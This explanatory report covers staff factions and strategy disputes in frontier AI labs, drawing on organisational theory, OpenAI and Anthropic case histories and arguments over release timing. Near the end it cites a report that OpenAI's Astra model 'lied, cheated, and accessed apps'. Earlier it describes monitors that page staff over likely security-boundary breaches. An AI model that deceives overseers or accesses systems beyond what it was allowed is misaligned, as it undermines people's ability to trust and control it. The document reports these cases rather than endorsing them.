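# Factions and Strategy Disputes Inside Frontier AI Labs

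## Who works in a frontier lab, and how their disputes become known

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI is usually included. The word "lab" dates from the years when these organisations mostly published research. They now also sell services to the public and raise very large sums from investors. People inside them disagree about when to release a model, what to optimise it for, which research to fund, what to publish and how fast to go. Many of these disagreements end quietly when a policy changes or someone moves to another team. A few have had larger effects. A group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

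### The parts of a lab

Team names change often and each company divides its teams differently, but most frontier labs have some version of these groups.

- Pretraining staff run the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Their work depends on compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips) that it takes to train and run models.
- Post-training staff shape how the model behaves. They show it further examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each answer or finished task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.
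- Safety staff find, measure or try to reduce the harm a model could do. Some of them work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.
- Responsible-AI teams deal with present harms such as bias, labour conditions, privacy and misinformation.
- Policy staff handle governments and regulation, and at some companies also study the social effects of the models.
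- Security staff protect the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that amount to the model itself. They also limit what a model can reach while colleagues test it.
- Product staff turn models into services people use and pay for.
- Leadership, meaning the chief executive and the senior executives, divides the compute and takes the final decision on a release.
- The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams sit inside much larger companies, whose boards also answer for advertising businesses.

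Safety work at a frontier lab is seldom done by one team. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) has separate entries for preparedness (testing for severe risks), for safety and alignment research, and for platform safety, whose staff write the usage policies and act against users who break them. Fourteen months earlier, the first version of OpenAI's rules on severe risk listed Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research as the teams to consult. OpenAI has since dissolved Superalignment. In a news story, "the safety team" could therefore refer to any of several teams, so it helps to check which one is meant.

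### One model, from training to release

Developing a model for release begins with executives deciding how much compute the company can afford for pretraining. Research leads choose the data and the design, and security staff control access to the machines. The central chart in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* shows pretraining leading to fine-tuning and then to evaluation, with further arrows between the three stages because developers go back and forth.

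Many teams first have a reason to want a say in a model during post-training. The scores in reinforcement learning combine several reward signals, and OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (May 2025) lists what the company considers when choosing them: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of the signals shape the finished model, and a product manager and a safety researcher who agree on every item in the list can still want different weights.

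Jessica (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, summarised OpenAI's testing routine as offline benchmarks, safety checks and "vibe checking", in which experts talk to the model to get a sense of how it feels to use. For the most severe risks, OpenAI has a formal procedure with two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group may advise release or, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, request further evaluation or stronger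 protections.

Much of this procedure rests on judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including test results. OpenAI must also record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The framework lists who may propose changes to the rules: the advisory group, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The list does not include a head of product or research by title, though either may be among the executives.

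The extent of the board's power is disputed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, wrote that the board's safety committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. At Anthropic, the corresponding body outside management is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect board members. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what other developers have already created. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review of such reports and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's change log. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also let staff anonymously report suspected breaches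 to a designated officer.

Not all companies follow this sequence. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the safety documentation a month later, according to *Pathways to AGI*, a critical history of the industry (Fletcher and Khan, 2026).

Internal deployment, when staff use the model inside the company, comes between the tests and the public release. Companies used to place few formal controls on it. By November 2026, OpenAI treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages, each with its own safeguards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If companies adopt that rule, safety staff will have a formal say while the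 model is still in training.

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model then in development, shows what an early intervention involves. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Its reasons included the Astra finding and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also described a new alarm system, in which automated monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. It expects those teams to pause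 the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model use it covers, and it draws on the same chips that researchers want for experiments.

### What makes a group a faction

A faction is a group of staff who share a view of what the company should do and act together, formally or informally, to get it adopted. When people use the word loosely, they usually leave out either the shared view or the joint action.

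A faction is a group of people who act together to influence company strategy. Members of the same department may disagree about strategy. Some safety researchers want a model released early because real use exposes faults that tests miss, while some product managers would rather wait. A personal feud may involve no policy at all, in which case it would end if one of the two people left. People can also hold different opinions without acting together on them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes two frontier-lab researchers who expect very different things from AI that can do AI research. One compared the moment to an event horizon past which they could not see, while the other thought the change was gradual and already under way. They would belong to factions only if they had found allies and pressed their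 employers to act on what they believed. In practice the categories overlap, since people in a feud recruit supporters and departments tend to hire people who agree with them.

Five disagreements recur across the companies. Safety and product staff disagree about how much to test and delay a launch. Some staff favor early release because they think companies and society learn from use, while others prefer to hold back because they think some mistakes cannot be undone. A third dispute is over whether to publish methods or the models themselves, which opponents fear rivals or criminals will use. Researchers also disagree about which technique will produce the next advance, and they compete for the compute to pursue their own. The fifth disagreement is over whether to focus first on the harms people already suffer from AI systems or on those that much more powerful systems might cause.

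One person can take different sides in different disputes. An engineer may favour quick product releases and strict secrecy about how the company built them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a public example. Field and colleagues cite him for the company's plan to build automated researchers that would improve AI further. OpenAI's *AI policy window* quotes him as calling for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including the possibility that AI comes to improve itself. The two positions are compatible, but labelling him "accelerate" or "slow down" would leave one of them out.

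### How outsiders find out

Companies' own statements are the easiest evidence to get, but they describe procedure better than conflict. OpenAI admitted in the Astra post that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This presumably annoyed some people, but the company named no one who had asked for the pause or opposed it. Even when accurate, such statements defend the company, which also chooses when to release them and who receives them first. Axios, for example, received the August announcement before other outlets did.

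Lawsuits bring out material that no company would volunteer. An exhibit such as an old email is strong evidence of what its author wrote that day, although one side's lawyers picked it out of thousands. A pleading is weaker evidence because it presents only what a party wants the court to believe. In his case against OpenAI, for instance, Musk claimed that GPT-4 and its close successors had already achieved a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Fletcher and Khan report. The definition of AGI had financial consequences because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it. People outside a case can also file briefs. Twelve former OpenAI employees did so in April 2025, arguing that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety, according to the press report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

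People who leave speak more than people who stay, since those who stay have confidentiality agreements, shares and colleagues to think of. People write resignation letters when their disagreement is strongest, and may leave out duller reasons for going, such as pay or a lost promotion. Memoirs come later, when the author knows how things turned out and has a reputation to protect. A leaked memo is useful because its author wrote it for colleagues, but whoever leaked it had a purpose and may have kept back the reply. Fletcher and Khan mention leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits, but the figure doesn't show outsiders who at either company wanted it or what they gave up in return.

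Anonymous interviews reach people who could not otherwise talk, but readers cannot judge how much the speaker saw or whether they hold a grudge. Secondhand accounts are even harder to judge. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the company's safety policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold it to. This may well be accurate, but it is a critic's memory of private talks with people he did not name.

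Early press accounts combine several of these weaknesses. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing*, from November 2023, presented Altman's dismissal as a clash between cautious scholar-engineers and the entrepreneurs who fund them. It acknowledged that the full story was not yet known, took the line-up of the board from Bloomberg, and said only that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, "may have persuaded" the outside directors. The board's own explanation concerned Altman's candour and did not mention the speed of release. The clash of cultures may have been real, but at that date it was an interpretation based on very few facts.

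Despite these biases, dates, headcounts and the wording of documents are fairly reliable whoever supplies them. Claims about motives need stronger support, either agreement between people with opposing interests or an admission that damages the speaker's own interests. Where the other side has replied to an accusation, the two should be read together. Silence is weak evidence of harmony, because disputes that colleagues settle among themselves leave few public traces. Outsiders know far more about quarrels at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind or Meta because OpenAI has had a lawsuit from a co-founder and a very public boardroom crisis, and this must account for some of its reputation for infighting.

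### What researchers say about debate at work

The interviews by Field and colleagues partly correct for this, since they include people who still work at the labs and so weren't explaining why they left. The researchers invited 182 people and spoke to 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven were research scientists at frontier companies, four had been, and most of the others were academics. The interviews were about automating AI research, which 20 of the 25 ranked among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

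All the participants at frontier companies said that people regularly discussed the subject at work and that their employers encouraged it. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves. Another said that even colleagues who did not believe in AGI took part, and that people at universities, by contrast, feared for their funding if they brought it up. An academic said that anyone who raised such scenarios risked a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot".

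This testimony is useful but limited. Seven volunteers cannot represent companies with thousands of staff, ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and all participants had the chance to review their quotations before publication. The interviews were also about the long-run future of AI research, which a chief executive loses little by encouraging staff to discuss. The interviewers did not ask whether staff can speak as freely against a launch planned for next month.

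Several participants at the labs also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for frontier companies. Consistent with this, most of the current lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while the academics' views varied more and several expected major obstacles. Selection is one explanation, but a former lab researcher attributed the difference to experience, having watched earlier objections fail one after another from the inside. Sceptics pointed to money, since labs answer to investors and gain from large promises. Field and colleagues cannot separate these causes with 25 interviews, and all three probably contribute. If selection explains much of the difference, then the safety researcher and the product manager who fight over a release date already agree that the technology will become extremely powerful fairly soon, which many academics doubt, and they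 disagree about what the company should do about it.

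## How factions form inside organisations

Colleagues can disagree about strategy for years and still work together. Whether they split into factions depends partly on things that have little to do with AI, such as how the company hires, which department brings in the money and who socialises with whom outside work. Social scientists developed most of the relevant theory between the 1960s and the 2000s, from studies of shops, universities, railways, banks and clubs.

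### The firm as a coalition

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, describes a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. It disputed the view of 1950s economists, who usually treated a company as a single decision-maker that maximises profit. In Cyert and March's account, the coalition's members bargain over what the company will do, and they compensate one another for staying, partly in money and partly in promises about policy. Nobody checks very carefully whether these promises are compatible, so the company ends up with several goals that can conflict.

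Cyert and March thought that companies mostly live with such conflicts. Each department works on its own part of a problem, and managers accept a plan that is good enough on every goal even if it is not the best on any. They also deal with goals one at a time. A factory may spend one quarter keeping production smooth and the next satisfying customers who want special orders, and nobody has to decide which matters more. Spare resources, which Cyert and March called organisational slack, make conflicts easier to live with. In good years, members of the coalition receive more than it would take to keep them, such as higher pay, extra staff or a favourite project. In bad years, managers can take some of it back. Conflict should therefore get worse when the slack runs out.

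Their evidence came from case studies of decisions inside companies and from a computer model of how one department of a large store set its prices. The model followed the buyer's rules of thumb and predicted 188 of 197 ordinary prices to the penny. This is good support for the idea that firms make decisions by routine. But a pricing model cannot test whether spare resources reduce conflict, and for that claim the book relies mostly on its case studies.

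A frontier lab fits the description fairly well. It needs researchers, investors, cloud providers and paying customers, and its leaders make promises to all of them. Axios made a similar point about the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, writing that the researchers and the entrepreneurs follow different principles but need each other. But slack is unevenly distributed. Investors supply enormous sums, so labs can raise salaries and form new teams, but chips are scarce, and money does not easily compensate a research group that has lost its share of the compute.

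Cyert and March's theory also helps explain why colleagues who saw the same behaviour from Sam Altman have long disagreed about it. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's critical history *Empire of AI*, reports that many people were unsure which side he was on because he had seemed sympathetic to each at different times. The more charitable ones thought he had the hard job of representing every view in the company. But in Hao's telling, Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, thought Altman told people what they wanted to hear to win their agreement, and that they discovered the misdirection too late. A leader who satisfies the members of a coalition one at a time will give both impressions, since the promises look reasonable until their recipients compare them. The theory cannot establish whether Altman was candid.

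### Power and critical resources

Some coalition members have more bargaining power than others. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organisation depends on outsiders for resources it needs to survive, and that whichever unit secures the scarcest and hardest to replace of these gains power inside the organisation. That unit can then use its power to win more of the budget, which strengthens it further. *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) sets out their general theory, known as resource dependence.

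The best-known evidence is Pfeffer and Salancik's earlier study of a large state university in the American Midwest, published in two papers in 1974. They measured the power of 29 departments by asking department heads to rate one another's influence and by counting seats on important committees. Powerful departments received a larger share of the budget than their workload, number of staff and national rank would explain, and their budgets followed student demand less closely. Outside grants and contracts were the best predictor of a department's power, and departments used that power most to obtain things in short supply, such as graduate fellowships.

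This finding is a correlation from one university. A department may seem influential to its neighbours because it already has a large budget, although the link with outside grants makes that less likely to be the full explanation.

The critical resource at a frontier lab changes over time. Researchers should hold most of the power when a company has no product and needs a research breakthrough to attract investors. Once subscriptions and business contracts pay for the chips, power should shift towards product staff. A serious security incident or a new law should strengthen the people who can show that a model is safe enough to run, and OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 is at least consistent with this. But after a dispute has ended, one can almost always find some resource that the winners controlled. It is easy to see now that OpenAI's board, which had the formal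 authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, could not run the company without its staff. Testing this idea properly would mean identifying the critical resource before anyone knew who had won.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) began by asking why the Nigerian railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them for the same freight. Hirschman argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained the loudest had they stayed, were the first to switch to lorries. The railways could absorb the lost revenue because the state backed them financially, so they lost their critics and were under little pressure to change.

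Hirschman generalised from this to an account of how people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). The possibility of leaving gives complaints some force, because managers have a reason to listen to people they might lose. But if leaving is too easy, people go before trying very hard to change anything. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, keeps some of the most concerned members inside for longer and gives them a reason to speak up. A threat to leave is most effective when the person making it clearly wants to stay.

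Hirschman also observed that when an organisation's decisions affect everyone, members can't escape the consequences by leaving. An American official who resigned over the Vietnam war still lived in the country that was fighting it. A member may therefore stay because even a little influence seems better than none. Hirschman thought this could go badly wrong, since the worse the policy becomes, the more convinced the member is that someone must stay to prevent something even worse. A safety researcher who believes that a careless lab could cause a global catastrophe is in much the same position. According to *Gods and Demons*, online forums on AI safety even encouraged people to take jobs at the labs they thought most needed watching, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. These people joined to exercise voice, whereas members usually join first and become dissatisfied later.

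People can also be loyal to something outside their organisation. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019), a study of conflict in social movements, describes a dispute in the National Organization for Women (NOW) over the Equal Rights Amendment. American unions had long defended special legal protections for working women, which the amendment would have invalidated. Many members with ties to the labour movement chose their union and left NOW, and one participant at the conference wondered whether NOW would have any members left. Their two loyalties had been compatible until NOW took a position on the amendment. AI safety staff often belong to a professional and social community that extends well beyond their employer, so they can face a similar conflict.

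### When differences line up

Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the idea of faultlines in 1998. A team's members may differ in many ways without dividing into factions if those differences cut across one another. For example, two colleagues who disagree about a launch may have joined in the same year or worked together at a previous company. When several differences separate the same people, an argument about one can revive all the others.

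Sherry Thatcher, Karen Jehn and Elaine Zanutto later turned this into a number. The calculation considers every way of splitting the group in two. For each split, one computes:

faultline strength = variation between the two subgroups ÷ total variation in the group

The highest value that any split produces is the strength of the group's faultline. It runs from 0 to 1.

This example uses two teams of four people and two traits, whether a person works on safety and whether they joined before the company had a product. Each trait is coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

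| Person | Team with matching traits: safety / joined early | Team with crossed traits: safety / joined early |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| B | yes / yes | yes / no |
| C | no / no | no / yes |
| D | no / no | no / no |

Both teams have two safety staff and two early employees, so they are equally diverse by a simple count. The average on each trait is 0.5, and every person is 0.5 away from it. Squaring that distance gives 0.25, and adding it up over four people and two traits gives a total variation of 2.

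In the matching team, the best split puts A and B against C and D. A and B each score 1 on both traits, and C and D each score 0, so all the variation lies between the pairs. The result is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, the maximum.

In the crossed team, the same split separates the two safety staff from the other two, which accounts for a variation of 1. Each pair contains one early and one late employee, so the pairs have the same average on that trait and it adds nothing. The result is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Splitting by date of joining also gives 0.5, setting one person against the other three gives a third, and pairing A with D gives 0. The strength of the faultline is the highest of these values, 0.5.

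The measure also gives a score of 1 to a team of three identical people and one who differs from them on both traits, even though one person hardly counts as a faction. The score depends on which traits the researcher includes, and it doesn't measure whether the team's members care about any of them.

Faultlines seem to capture something that ordinary measures of diversity miss. In an experiment in a field setting, Lau and Murnighan (2005), *Interactions within groups and subgroups*, found that faultlines explained more of the variation in satisfaction, psychological safety, team learning and expected performance than measures of any single trait. Work conversations across subgroups were effective in groups with weak faultlines. Managers who respond to a split by arranging more joint meetings may therefore be using a remedy that works best in less divided groups, which need it least.

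Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, studied the point when people leave a group, using one study with imagined scenarios and two laboratory studies with small task groups. They found that groups in conflict tended to split along existing subgroup boundaries. Members of these temporary groups had no careers, mortgages or shares at stake, so the experiments are better evidence about where a group will split than about how readily a company will split.

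Factions can form between groups that did not disagree at first. *Why do faultlines matter?* (2007) describes a computer simulation in which team members like people who resemble them, dislike people who do not, and move their opinions towards those they like and away from those they dislike. Strong faultlines damaged cohesion even when members' initial opinions were unrelated to their other traits. The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, but it suggests that a lab's safety and product staff could come to hold opposite views on a subject that had not divided them before, such as open publication.

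### Friends and new recruits

The classic real-world example is a university karate club that Wayne Zachary described in a 1977 study. Zachary followed the club for about three years while a dispute grew between its instructor, who wanted to charge more for lessons, and its president, who wanted to keep the price down. The officers eventually dismissed the instructor, and his supporters left to set up a new club with him. Zachary had recorded which of the 34 members spent time together outside lessons and in how many settings. He used an algorithm to find the weakest place to cut this network between the instructor and the president, and predicted that each member would follow the leader on their side of the cut. He was right about 33 of the 34.

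The exception was a member who had leaned towards the president but went with the instructor because he was three weeks away from his black belt test. The officers planned to change the style of karate, so if he had sided with them he would have had to start again as a beginner.

The result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Zachary already knew who the two leaders were and observed the friendships during the quarrel, which may have weakened some of them. Still, it shows how much of a split an observer can predict without knowing members' opinions on the price of karate lessons.

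Companies can influence these ties through hiring. Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado (2010) compared two Bolivian banks, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, that made small loans to poor people and needed to be profitable. BancoSol recruited people with experience in banking or social work, hoping the two groups would learn from each other, but they formed hostile camps. Los Andes avoided a comparable split. It hired mainly graduates with little work experience, who did not yet think of themselves as bankers or social workers, trained them on the job, and taught them to take pride in lending well.

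Two banks are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, but the comparison is evidence against the common intuition that an organisation with two missions should hire committed believers in each. Frontier labs have largely done what BancoSol did, recruiting experienced safety researchers and experienced product managers for separate jobs and relying on a shared mission statement to keep them united.

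### OpenAI's "tribes"

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the groups inside the organisation as "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023. The word suggests that he saw groups with some identity of their own several years before the boardroom crisis. But one quoted word is thin evidence, and it does not show whether he was warning staff about the divisions or merely acknowledging them.

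*Gods and Demons* describes one group in more detail, which Hao calls the Safety clan. Many of its members were early followers of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Hao writes that funding for AI safety research connected with the movement exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. The money and growing interest brought new people into the field, who replenished OpenAI's safety staff after Anthropic's founders left. She adds that the movement's followers in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived, partied and slept with one another. They also had their own vocabulary, such as "p(doom)" for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

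Hao plainly dislikes the movement, and she does not say how many OpenAI staff belonged to it. If she is even roughly right, though, the same division separated people by job, friends, ethical outlook and sometimes source of funding. It may also have separated them by when they joined. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, contrasted OpenAI's newer recruits in product, sales and marketing with the research and safety staff who had come earlier.

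At OpenAI, colleagues could easily guess who was on which side. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2023 that, before the board dismissed Sam Altman, employees had been arguing over whether the company was developing AI safely enough. At a staff meeting after the dismissal, at least two people asked Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Some employees took the question to imply that Sutskever had thought Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly. They were inferring his motive from a division they already knew about, so their interpretation is evidence that the division existed, but it may be wrong about his motive.

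### Anthropic's changing staff

Anthropic's early employees had fairly similar backgrounds. Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. The company had a safety team before it had a product. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees and had just gone public. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

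A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had sought a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. Amodei made the same case at the stock market launch, saying that an obsession with safety was in the company's "DNA from the start" (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Both statements describe what the company and its founders want, while the former employees' complaint was about whether thousands of newer colleagues share those aims. That cannot be settled from these statements or from five sources.

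Anthropic seems to have the conditions for a faultline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) describes an analysis by the investor Paul Kedrosky, who estimated that the median employee had been at the company for about nine months. He also thought that recent recruits might hold stock at much higher prices than earlier employees. If so, background, length of service and wealth could all divide employees along roughly the same line. Kedrosky is an outsider who based his estimate on the company's age and growth, and he gave no numbers for employees' holdings. If his estimate is right, some 2,500 people had joined since about February 2026. The early employees would then be a small minority with a great deal of seniority and money, rather than one of two camps of similar size.

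Anthropic tries to select recruits for commitment. Fore (2026) writes in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and that Amodei had reportedly expressed concern about AI workers putting money before mission. The stock question may deter a few candidates who only want the money, but any well-prepared candidate can guess the right answer. Los Andes relied more on what it did with people after hiring them.

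Much of the conflict that Nolan describes is between Anthropic and its former allies outside the company. Steven Adler, who used to do safety research at OpenAI and now runs an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told her that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. An employee whose friends hold such views has the same problem as the union women in NOW. The change in Anthropic's staff could therefore divide old employees from new ones, and could also divide the old employees over whether to side with the company or with the community they came from.

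### Where AI labs differ

Most of these theories assume that employees are fairly easy to replace and lose a lot by leaving, but leading AI researchers are scarce and rivals will hire them quickly. This makes them a critical resource in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense, and a small group of them can win concessions that a much larger group of ordinary employees could not. Because they can leave so easily, disagreements may also end in departures before anybody has argued very hard, as Hirschman would have expected.

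Equity works against division, because employees with valuable shares they cannot yet sell have a strong reason to stay and keep the company intact, whatever they think of its strategy. In November 2023, some OpenAI staff feared losing the chance to sell equity worth millions of dollars, according to a Slashdot summary of a later Atlantic article. Safety and product staff could both have had that fear, so shared ownership probably weakened the faultline between them for a few days. Equity also makes loyalty hard to observe, because an employee who stays out of belief in the mission looks much like one who is waiting to sell.

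A stock market listing can also affect whether employees stay and how freely they speak. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what would happen once many of its staff had become millionaires. Some may leave, while others may stay and speak more freely because they no longer need the salary. As of early December 2026, weeks after the listing, it is too soon to tell which effect is larger.

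The hardest problem for the faultline measure is that "works on safety" is not really a yes-or-no trait. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live blog of the trial in Musk's case, OpenAI director Zico Kolter said about 200 people worked on safety there, including the alignment team, which helps train the models. *Gods and Demons* points out that several of OpenAI's most valuable techniques also began as safety projects. They include scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and compute, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Together with work on code generation, these techniques led to the language models that made the company commercially successful.

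Safety staff thus helped to create the resource that later gave product staff their power. Hao writes that many safety staff felt Altman had taken over their work and turned it against their values. A bank can tell its social workers from its bankers by their previous jobs, but safety and product staff at OpenAI were harder to separate because the same work could serve both groups' aims. A researcher who made a model follow instructions more reliably made it both safer and easier to sell, and could not avoid the second effect without giving up the first. Staff could still argue about when the company should release the model, and to whom.

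## Release now or hold back

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing models early and in steps, so that the company and the rest of society can learn from their use. OpenAI has defended it most often, though its competitors now release models in much the same way. Staff who want to hold a model back usually want more evidence first, or a smaller group of users, and rarely want it withheld permanently.

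### Arguments for early release

Supporters of early release argue first that testing is limited, because a company can employ a few hundred testers while millions of users will try things that no employee thought of. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its technology. Good evidence supports this, including OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 after users noticed how much it flattered them. But relying on users to discover faults means that those users are also the first people harmed.

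Supporters also argue that society copes better with several small changes than with one large one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that a gradual transition would give the public and policymakers time to understand what was happening. OpenAI added in a cybersecurity plan that advanced capabilities are unlikely to stay within a few American labs for long, so trusted defenders need wide access to the tools. The argument for gradual release holds only if releases are far enough apart for people to adjust, and schools and regulators can hardly adapt to a new model every few weeks. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) described a company working "at breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models released in September 2026 and another planned for October.

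A third argument is that revenue pays for safety work. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that researchers can do much of the most important safety work only on very capable models, which are expensive to train. But the same revenue also pays for stronger models, and the argument does not settle how a company should divide the money.

Finally, a rival may release something similar anyway, in which case holding back only changes whose model people use. OpenAI added a version of this argument to its rules on severe risk in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risk has really changed and announcing the adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats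 to human survival. The argument about rivals is convenient for anyone who already wants to launch, because nobody can disprove a prediction about a competitor before the launch date.

### Arguments for holding back

The basic argument for waiting is that a company can always release a model later but cannot take a release back. This is literally true of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2025 Altman delayed OpenAI's open model for more safety tests and wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it or what competitors have learned from it.

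Another argument is that a successful launch shows competitors what is technically possible and that customers will pay for it, and helps them raise money to catch up. If the technology is dangerous, a company that launches early may lead competitors to build the models it worries about most sooner.

Both sides agree that tests are inadequate but draw opposite conclusions. People who want to wait point out that the most capable models are the hardest to measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, reports that Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, which cannot show how much more the model could do. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so its staff built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. They were still designing the test while preparing the model for release.

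Once executives have chosen a launch date and told their business partners, safety researchers find it harder to ask for more time. They may have to show that the model is dangerous enough to cancel the launch, when the launch should have depended on someone showing that the model was safe.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two colleagues, Ruth and Martin, disagree about whether to release a model although they agree on how dangerous it is. Released today, it would do 100 units of harm. Three more months of safety work would reduce that to 40. A less careful rival is building something similar, and if the rival launches first, most users will go there and its model will do 140 units of harm. If p is the probability that the rival launches within the three months, then:

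expected harm from waiting = 140p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 100p

Waiting is better if the expected harm from waiting is less than 100 units, which is true when p is below 60%. Ruth puts p at 20%, so she expects 60 units of harm from waiting and wants to hold back. Martin puts it at 90%, so he expects 130 units and wants to launch. Further tests of their own model would not help them agree, but better information about the rival might.

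Now suppose Ruth convinces Martin that launching today would also make the rival rush its next model, adding another 30 units of harm. He then estimates 130 units of harm from either launching or waiting, so he no longer has a preference.

The rival may be making the same calculation. If each company is almost certain that the other will launch, both will hurry, even though both would prefer that neither did. An agreement to wait could solve this if each could check that the other was keeping to it. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival labs, at a staff meeting in September 2026. Siddiqui adds that agreement might be difficult to reach.

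### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI first had this argument in public over GPT-2, a text generator announced on 14 February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

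In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, which took about $50,000 of cloud computing. This supports the claim that if a lab holds a model back, someone else will release it anyway, at least when the method is public and the cost is low. The absence of misuse is harder to interpret, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or spammers may have had cheaper ways to write spam.

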